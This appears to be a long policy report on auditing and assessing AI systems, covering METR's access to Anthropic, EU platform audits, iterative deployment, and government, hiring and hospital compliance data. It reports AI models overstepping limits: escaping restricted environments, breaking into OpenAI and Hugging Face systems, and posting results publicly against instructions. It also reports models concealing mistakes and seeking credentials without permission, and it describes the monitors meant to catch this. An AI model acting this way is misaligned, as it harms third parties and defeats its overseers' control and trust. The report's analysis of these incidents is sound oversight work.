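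| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend the limited level as a minimum for frontier AI and the moderate level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they judged that only the limited level was achievable. They thought the high level might be ready in early 2027 if serious investment began soon, and the very high level later that year. They intend the very high level for purposes such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume the other might cheat.

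An audit's conclusion should make the level of assurance clear. At AAL-1, the auditor might report that three weeks of querying the system produced no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might report that it had also repeated the company's own tests and checked that staff followed the release procedure. A company could describe either system as "independently audited" in a press release, although the AAL-1 auditor took the company's word for almost everything except the model's answers.

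Even a good audit goes out of date. The retail chain's vendor could update the ranking model the day after the auditor leaves, and frontier developers change their systems constantly. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to specify the model version and settings each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion to lapse when those change. Auditors would thoroughly examine the parts of a company that change slowly, such as its governance, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would monitor for changes between reviews.

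Deep access also creates a risk, because an evaluator that knows several developers' secrets is worth attacking. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks. In March, attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case. A developer can reduce this risk by having auditors work on its premises and machines, but the developer then controls the equipment the auditors use to examine it.

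### METR's changing terms

METR's agreements with developers have changed a great deal in a few years. It did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. It had no right to share its findings outside the companies and lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. It asked people not to call the work an audit.

By 2025 METR was publishing its conclusions, with some redactions. METR's Lucas Sato wrote that its GPT-5 evaluation left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He wrote that none of this had affected the conclusions. For its review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report in October 2025, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. When it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated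 research, METR also had five passages missing from the public version, an internal review of the report and some of the company's monitoring results.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the next step, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined the risk of AI agents running inside the companies without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public facts it could disclose. METR then wrote a public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, but had no right to approve it.

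The companies could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions. Each company could also withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved such information for the report. Readers of the published report know that four companies stayed to the end, but they would not know if a fifth had withdrawn after seeing its private report.

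METR depends on its relationships with the companies for its work, and is unusually frank about their effect. It says they influenced the terms of the pilot and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to challenge. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices may be sensible for an organisation that needs the companies to keep cooperating, but they make the report less useful to readers who want to know which of the four is the least careful.

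*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's review of Anthropic's August argument, carried out under an agreement that let the company veto publication or redact any part. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed some wording and part of its method after the company's comments, but none of its conclusions. Even an unused veto can affect a review, because the reviewers know about it while they write.

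On 15 October 2026, five days before that review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, office space and access similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories of sensitive information that it defined beforehand, and it decides whether a passage belongs in one of them.

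### What Anthropic redacted in November

In the first large assessment with this kind of access, METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and analysed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

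For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a wider right than the predefined categories in its October announcement. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it, and did so at the top of the report. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but it writes that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

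The company's reason is serious, because publishing a recipe for faster AI research would add to the risk METR was assessing. But METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine them. A second group of experts would be most useful in that situation, but the redactions keep outsiders from seeing the evidence. Cotra had argued six weeks earlier that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can tell good evaluators from overly friendly ones. Outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but they would no longer have to trust that the evaluators had judged every hard question correctly.

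Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the work, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed this, which its earliest agreements would not have allowed. Brundage and colleagues suggest a stricter rule from financial auditing, in which the auditor draws an unfavourable conclusion if the company refuses a request without good reason. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to justify the cancellation to METR or accept a worse report.

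### Compulsory audits under the Digital Services Act

Developers chose to invite METR in, but large online platforms in the European Union are legally required to undergo outside audits. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year how their services might spread illegal content or harm elections, children, public health or fundamental rights. They must also pay an independent firm to audit their compliance at least once a year. These audits are the largest set of compulsory outside checks on risk assessments in a field close to AI.

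The act includes several safeguards that advocates of AI auditing want. A firm cannot audit a platform if it has sold that platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous twelve months, and an auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it is not fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt the recommendations or explain in writing why it will not. The platform must then publish the audit report and its response, though it may remove confidential information.

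The platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024. Large accounting and consulting firms carried out most of the audits. The auditors broadly found that the platforms met most of their individual duties but fell short on some. Several auditors gave no opinion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. That may have been prudent, but it left readers without an outside view on some of the points in greatest doubt.

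Critics have focused on the act's criteria, which require platforms to assess their risks "diligently" without stating how thorough an assessment has to be. Auditors therefore relied heavily on definitions and benchmarks from the platforms themselves, and could find that a platform had followed its process without determining whether the process caught the important risks. Daphne Keller, a lawyer at Stanford University, warned in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024) that audits would push companies towards whatever they can standardise and count. For instance, a platform can measure how quickly it answers complaints more easily than how much its recommendations distress teenagers. Platforms also choose their own auditors, and a firm that hopes to keep the contract has a reason to soften its criticism.

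These are real weaknesses, but compulsory audits have achieved some things that METR's agreements have not. Platforms cannot quietly withdraw from an audit partway through, and they must respond publicly to a negative opinion. Frontier AI auditors have had deeper access to the technology, but no right to that access.

### Too close, too few and without powers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges replies that METR is too close to the company, has too few people and has only authority that Anthropic can withdraw.

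Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from the audit. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens (credit for using their models), which would otherwise cost it a great deal. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND programme that got its money from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges concedes, however, that nobody can prove the money was meant for METR from the start.

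METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. It also has a policy on conflicts of interest and promises to disclose any it cannot remove. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute. These arrangements address the simplest worry, that Anthropic could buy a favourable report, but not METR's dependence on access, which matters more to it than fees would. In other fields, an auditor that gets more than 10 or 15 percent of its income from one client may count as too dependent on it. METR would pass that test easily, but it could do little of its present work if the companies stopped inviting it. It told readers in November that criticising redactions might affect its future access, according to Bot Mutiny, and it disclosed the redactions anyway. That is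 some evidence of independence, though the companies have not yet faced a finding that would stop a release.

The complaint about staff numbers is partly right. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, while Anthropic employs thousands. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks put in about 28 weeks of work, all on a single question. Auditors check samples, so they don't need as many people as the company has, but a team this small has to choose which parts of the company to leave unexamined. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it should be able to hire, if enough qualified people exist. Many of the people who understand frontier models best already work for the companies or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would let some shareholders who disclose their holdings serve as specialists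 on an audit, but never as lead auditors.

Gyges's strongest point is that METR lacks a bank supervisor's powers. A bank supervisor works for the state, and a bank cannot ask the supervisor to leave. METR can publish a critical report, which may embarrass a company or alert a regulator, but METR cannot order anyone to repair a fault. After METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production systems. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not verified this.

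Anthropic defends its approach on the practical grounds that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can read that information and report their reasoned conclusions. The company agrees that evaluators should not hold shares in it or depend on it. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Using several evaluators spreads the work and makes any one friendship less important, but Anthropic selects all of them. According to EconoTimes, the company has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence. By planning this proposal, Anthropic in effect accepts much of what Gyges says about voluntary arrangements.

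### Pledges and a proposed testing body

Within a few days of one another in September 2026, the leaders of several frontier developers called for more outside checking. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) collects their proposals. Amodei asked every frontier developer to give evaluators employee-like access and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require developers to embed outside evaluators. Elon Musk proposed that leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models before release. Rivals would have the expertise and few reasons to be lenient, but they would also learn a good deal about competing models.

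Several companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A developer could probably meet this pledge, as described, with either a three-week test through queries, at the limited end of the assurance scale, or a year of employee-like access.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. The talks followed a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who cited the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers, as a model for such a body. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, says inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare. Reproducing a test may also require the model's weights,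 and the software around a model can change the result so much that a weaker model outperforms a stronger one. If one body tested every model with the same software and put the same effort into drawing out each model's abilities, its results would at least be comparable.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find faults but "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants standards for measurement, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix what testers find and a clear division of responsibilities. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and expulsion ends most of a broker's business because American law requires most firms to be members. An AI testing body that the companies set up themselves would have no such power over a developer that released a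 model despite a failed test.

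## The case for light assessment before release and monitoring after it

Even a testing body that could block a release would judge a system before most of its users had used it. Some developers, academics and business groups think that is too early to learn much, because harm depends on who uses a system and for what, and nobody can list those uses in advance. They argue that an organisation should assess a system briefly, release it to a few people, watch closely and correct faults quickly, putting the money it saves on paperwork into monitoring.

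Rare faults are the best argument for light assessment before release and monitoring after it. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 20,000. A developer that runs 2,000 test conversations has about a 10 percent chance of seeing the fault. If the developer then releases the chatbot to 1 percent of an eventual 10 million weekly conversations, it can expect five cases in the first week, compared with 500 in a full release. The small release exposes a fault that testing would probably have missed, but five people receive dangerous advice without having agreed to take part in a test.

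### OpenAI's iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes the approach to a change in the company's view of how AI progresses. OpenAI once expected a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones, so it treated early models, such as the GPT-2 language model it held back in 2019, with more caution than their abilities seemed to need. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, developers can learn a lot about making the next system safe from how people use the current one, and society has time to adapt between steps.

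Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI before he wrote about auditing, accused the company of rewriting this history, according to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company*. OpenAI uses GPT-2 as an example of the old approach, but it released the model in stages, which looks much like the new approach.

By 2022, two years after first giving outside developers access to its models, OpenAI had some evidence for this approach. Its *Language model safety and misuse* reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones the company had feared most. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a more detailed case, involving a model built to work alone for very long periods, which staff had limited use of. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. On one task, it spent an hour finding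 a way out of its restricted environment, then posted its results on a public website despite instructions to post them only internally.

OpenAI's existing tests had not covered such behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It gives no counts, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked the result. The case is still good evidence that use can reveal faults that tests miss, but it is weaker evidence for doing less testing. OpenAI calls evaluations before deployment "essential".

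### Safety outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, doubt that testing a model can settle whether it is safe. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they use the example of a phishing email that tells an employee about an urgent deadline and asks her to click on a link. The email may be identical to a genuine one, because only the page behind the link is malicious. The model has no access to that page, so it could refuse every phishing email only by refusing to write emails at all.

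Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be placed where attacks arrive, as email scanners and lists of blocked websites are. They think red-teamers should find out what attackers will soon be able to do, so that defenders can prepare, rather than ask whether someone could misuse a model, since they believe the answer is always yes. They want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer that discovers a danger it cannot fix must admit to releasing the model anyway.

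They also think it is easier to catch misuse afterwards than to prevent it, because an investigator can look at everything an account has done. Say one account in 10,000 belongs to a criminal, and a certain kind of request is twice as likely to come from a criminal as from a marketer. After one such request, the odds are still about 5,000 to 1 that the user is innocent. After twenty, they are about 100 to 1 that the user is a criminal, provided the requests are independent. Real requests are seldom independent, so suspicion should grow more slowly. But a filter that checks each request separately cannot combine the evidence at all.

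In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket rules don't help anyone decide where to put them. The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

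Changes in AI since 2024 have weakened their argument more than O'Keefe's reply did. Models then mostly produced text for a person to use, whereas an AI agent that writes an email, builds the page it links to and sends it has far more of the context. Some abilities are also dangerous in almost anyone's hands. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the highest threshold for cyberattacks. Whether such an ability leads to harm still depends on the user, since a defender can use it to find and repair flaws, but a developer would be foolish not to measure it before release.

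### The cost of compliance

Business groups complain that assessments cost small firms too much. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), by ACT, a trade association for small technology companies, cites European Commission estimates that put the cost of compliance for a single high-risk product in the hundreds of thousands of euros. A cost of €200,000 would be 10 percent of annual revenue for a start-up that earns €2 million, but 0.01 percent for a company that earns €2 billion. The EU has postponed these duties, but ACT points out that a later deadline does not make them cheaper. The European AI Forum (EAIF), another industry group, asked the EU in 2025 to remove or narrow provisions that "add burden without safety gain".

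American businesses made similar arguments against a 2024 Colorado law that required deployers to assess their AI systems for discrimination. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to Governor Jared Polis that small firms might give up tools that help them compete with larger ones, and that existing laws already covered many uses of AI. Polis signed the bill but warned of a "complex compliance regime", according to *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* in The Sum & Substance.

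In May 2026 Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's AI law. *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, lists annual impact assessments and risk-management programmes among the duties the new law removed. Organisations must instead tell people when AI plays a major part in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, and the people affected can ask for a human review and correct wrong information, according to The Sum & Substance's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* (2026). Michelle Daily had applied for scientific-writing jobs at age 60 without getting an interview, and a career coach told her that AI programs were rejecting her. She testified that the new law was "not ideal" but would have made a difference in her case.

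A right to review helps people who know about it and have the energy to use it. If the retail chain's tool ranked 400 older applicants too low and three of them complained, the chain could correct three decisions without noticing the pattern. The privacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the legislature removed "many important safety and testing requirements", including reports to the state's attorney general.

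The evidence on costs is also one-sided. PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* cites a Commission estimate that simplifying the EU's AI rules could save between €297 million and €433 million. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates for the wider package overly simplistic and argues that other effects could outweigh the savings. Business groups have a good case that compliance is expensive and that small firms bear proportionately more of the cost, but they have not shown that compliance fails to reduce harm. Colorado provides no evidence either way, because its first law never took effect. Supporters of impact assessments also have little evidence, because few of them have tested whether the assessments prevent harm.

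### What the approach requires

An organisation that assesses lightly before release needs to start with a limited release and set conditions for expanding it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, describes the usual engineering practice, a canary release. It recommends that developers widen access gradually and set triggers, such as a data leak or an unusual pattern of actions, that automatically restore the previous version. The retail chain could let the tool rank applications in one region while recruiters there still read every CV. The chain should write down beforehand which results would make it stop the trial.

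The first stage also has to last long enough for monitoring to detect problems. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice five times a week and the developer's monitoring detects one case in five, or an average of one a week. The chance of detecting at least one case is only about 35 percent after three days, but 63 percent after a week and 95 percent after three weeks. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 as GPT-6 Astra, first to a limited set of organisations, with access for paying ChatGPT users due "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Its most advanced cybersecurity features stayed with a small group of testers. The limited stage was short for everything else, and competition gives a company good reason to keep it short.

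Monitoring an AI agent is harder than monitoring a chatbot because the agent may have deleted files before anyone reads the log. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends checking actions before they take effect. Fixed rules can block clearly forbidden actions, while a second monitor looks for sequences of ordinary steps that do not fit the task. Monitoring is also expensive, and OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

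Some harms give no sign that anything is wrong. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that harms without a clear beginning, or with effects spread over many people, may take longer to detect. Most applicants hear nothing from the chain, so an applicant whom the tool ranks low because of her age would not know there was anything to report. To find the problem, the chain would have to collect applicants' ages and compare their ranks, which is much the same work as a thorough assessment before release.

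Somebody then has to report what goes wrong, find the cause and check that the fix worked. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents from training and testing, in which models had concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, or uploaded files to public sites. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the earliest dated from the previous October, so outsiders learned of it about eleven months later. OpenAI has since promised to report simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, especially those involving other organisations, can take longer. The promise is voluntary, and the industry has no common standard for disclosure.

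Finally, the organisation must be able to withdraw or change the system, which can be difficult once it relies on it. For example, a retail chain that has dismissed half its recruiters cannot easily switch off the tool that ranks job applicants.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of these controls. Anyone can copy the weights, run the model privately and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer cannot see what users do or take the model back. OpenAI accepts that developers deciding whether to publish weights should consider how a malicious person might modify them. The logic of iterative deployment therefore implies that a model with open weights needs more assessment before release, because its developer will have little chance to correct a mistake afterwards.

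Narayanan and Kapoor reply that assessments should measure marginal risk, which is what a release adds to the risk from existing models and tools. They and their colleagues had found that open models added little risk when used to detect software flaws automatically, but substantial risk when used to produce intimate images of people without their consent. They suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. This requirement would not cover a criminal running a model on a private computer, and the finding on software flaws predates models with Astra's abilities.

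Open models also help defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model after Anthropic's models refused to help, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*.

### Harms that nobody can undo

A quick correction does little good if the damage is permanent. After OpenAI's long-running model posted its results publicly, the company soon closed the submission, but other researchers had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest cite it. The information was harmless, but if it had been patients' records or instructions for a weapon, closing the submission would still have come too late to keep others from reading it.

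OpenAI's answer rests on its belief that progress is gradual. If each system is only a little more capable than the last, small accidents should alert developers to the risk of large ones. For models whose risks outweigh their benefits, OpenAI proposes testing them in secure settings, giving access only to trusted users, or releasing the models' outputs instead of the models themselves. These precautions are sensible, but they work only if the developer recognises a dangerous model before releasing it, which requires a thorough assessment. Progress is also not reliably gradual. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that capabilities had grown faster than the company expected.

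Narayanan and Kapoor have since argued for resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover, as the main approach to catastrophic risk. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens summarises their fear that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, then objects that AI may change human life more than any earlier invention. Resilience works well against fraud, where a bank can refund the victim, but offers much less against an engineered pandemic.

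### Use before any release

The attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, before any staged release could begin. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Forlini reports that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it occurred. OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which models used tools.

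OpenAI replies that its later tests showed the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident. That is a fair defence of the products, but it also means that a model can be more dangerous during testing than after release. Many security experts said that basic security controls could have prevented many such incidents, and OpenAI accepts part of the blame on this point.

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and extended its monitoring. It now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. It has also moved some assessment to a much earlier stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before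 they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results.

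## Are the assessments done, and which systems do they cover?

All these approaches depend on organisations carrying out their assessments. Most published figures on whether they do are self-reported, and an organisation that skipped an assessment has a reason not to admit it. Public auditors can ask for the documents, so their counts are the best place to start, although most cover governments.

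### The Dutch government's algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine government algorithms against a set of basic requirements, which it had to draw up first because the government had none. Three passed, including the system that decides whether people are medically fit to drive (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The police did not check for bias in the system that forecasts where and when incidents are likely. The office responsible for identity data had outsourced an algorithm that judges the quality of passport photographs, and could not verify that the judgements were correct. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

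Nine algorithms are too few to show how common these faults are across a government, but the findings do not rely on the agencies' own claims. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024) later made a much broader count. The Court asked 70 government organisations to list the AI systems they were using, were trying out or had tried in the previous five years. All 70 replied, and they listed 433 systems in total. Of these, 120 were in use, 167 were on trial and most of the rest had ended.

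The Netherlands Court of Audit asked organisations whether they had made a documented risk assessment for each of 287 AI systems in use or on trial. They answered yes for 132 systems (46 percent) and no for 81 (28 percent), and did not know for the other 74 (26 percent). Some of those 74 may have been assessed, so if the other answers are right, the share with an assessment is between 46 and 72 percent. *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024), the Court's English summary, is therefore slightly too strong in stating that organisations say they have not weighed the risks of more than half the systems.

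The Court did not check the organisations' own answers to the survey, so they may be wrong. It also did not examine the quality of the 132 assessments. Some organisations said that a system was still at an early stage and that they would assess it before putting it into use. Waiting is reasonable for a trial with invented data, but less so for one that uses real people's files. The published figures do not separate trials from systems in use, so the share of live systems without an assessment could be much smaller than the overall figure suggests.

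The organisations themselves considered 30 systems high-risk under the EU's AI Act, and a third of these had no risk assessment. Central government agreed in 2022 to examine the human rights impact of new high-risk AI systems, according to the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of the Dutch parliament. The agreement did not cover older systems, which may explain some of the missing assessments.

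The organisations classed 155 systems as minimal risk, 60 as limited and 30 as high, and could not classify 42. The Court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, pointed out that organisations have an incentive to choose a minimal rating, because it brings no further duties under the AI Act. Of three organisations with systems for comparing fingerprints, one rated its system minimal risk, another limited and the third high. The Court notes that they may have used the systems for different purposes, which can affect the rating under the law. But several organisations admitted that their ratings were provisional, and one had simply put its less complex systems and those with no external impact in the lowest class.

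The 46 percent includes very different kinds of work. The organisations named about two dozen instruments, from a full human rights assessment to quick scans and a business case. Most of the assessments were about privacy. A privacy assessment at the retail chain could establish where the CVs go and how long the vendor keeps them without showing which applicants the ranking tool puts at the bottom. The organisations also did not know whether 42 of the 120 systems in use were performing as expected, so they could not properly weigh those systems' benefits against their risks.

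The government's public algorithm register contained only 22 of the 433 systems in 2024. It grew from 675 algorithms to 1,000 during 2025, but it also covers algorithms that are not AI. The Court has continued to audit individual systems, and the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026) found that the algorithm Dutch Customs uses for export checks needed improvement. The Court does not appear to have repeated its full count, so it is unclear whether the 46 percent has risen.

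### Federal agencies in the United States

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found similar gaps in the inventories of AI systems that agencies compile before assessing risks. In December 2023 it reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it examined had declared about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI. Only five of the 20 had given complete information about each use, and the other 15 had left out information or made errors. An agency will struggle to assess a system that is missing from its inventory, or to identify its riskiest systems if the entries are wrong.

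A second GAO audit, from December 2024, examined AI risks to critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks. All the agencies responsible for these sectors sent the Department of Homeland Security the required risk assessments. But the GAO found that none of the assessments fully evaluated the level of risk, because none measured both how much harm an event would cause and how likely it was. The agencies therefore could not properly match their safeguards to their risks. They said they had been given only 90 days, and the GAO also blamed the department's guidance, which left out some of what a sound assessment needs.

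The Dutch Court counted assessments without reading them, and the GAO audit suggests that many of the 132 may have been incomplete.

### New York City's hiring-tool law

Private employers seldom have to show anyone their assessments. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is an exception. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before its use. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

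The audit does not cover age or disability, so the retail chain could publish a flawless audit of its ranking tool even if the tool put every applicant over fifty at the bottom. The law also sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with it, although the figure might help someone suing under other laws.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for compliance by searching their websites and job postings as an applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5 percent of the employers had posted an audit. These figures do not rely on self-reporting, and another team could repeat the search.

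The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools at all. Others may have decided that the law did not apply to theirs, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters consider a score alongside several other factors can decide that its tool is out of scope, and it does not have to publish that decision. If only 18 of the 391 employers had tools within the law's scope, all 18 posted their audits, but if 180 did, nine in ten of those broke the law. The students' search could not distinguish between these possibilities, which is why Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance".

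The same discretion may make the published audits look better than the tools in general are. Nearly all of the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, but an employer that receives a bad result has a good reason to reconsider whether its tool is covered.

In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of the audits. Auditors said they had difficulty getting the data they needed. The law defined a covered tool and an independent auditor so vaguely that auditors, vendors and employers had to work out for themselves what it required. Groves and colleagues concluded that the resulting interpretations failed to protect applicants. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how often these problems occurred, but they explain how an employer could pay for an audit and learn little from it.

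In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department mostly waited for complaints, and it had received two in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, about three-quarters never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They could not confirm these because whether the law covers a tool depends on how the employer uses it, which they could not tell from a website.

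### Hospitals

Hospitals use predictive models for tasks such as estimating which patients are likely to deteriorate overnight. A model that worked well where it was developed may do worse at a hospital whose patients are older or poorer, so each hospital needs to test it on its own records. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. They found that 65 percent used predictive models. Of those, 61 percent had tested them for accuracy on local data and 44 percent had tested them for bias.

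Of the hospitals with models, 79 percent got them from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Hospitals that built their own models or had high operating margins were more likely to test locally. This is worrying because the patients of a poorer hospital that buys its model are the least likely to resemble those the developer had in mind.

The federal government's analysis of the following year's survey gave much higher figures, with 82 percent of users testing for accuracy and 74 percent for bias. Practice may have improved that quickly, but both surveys rely on hospitals' own reports, and a "yes" could mean anything from one check of one model to regular tests of every model.

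### What companies say about themselves

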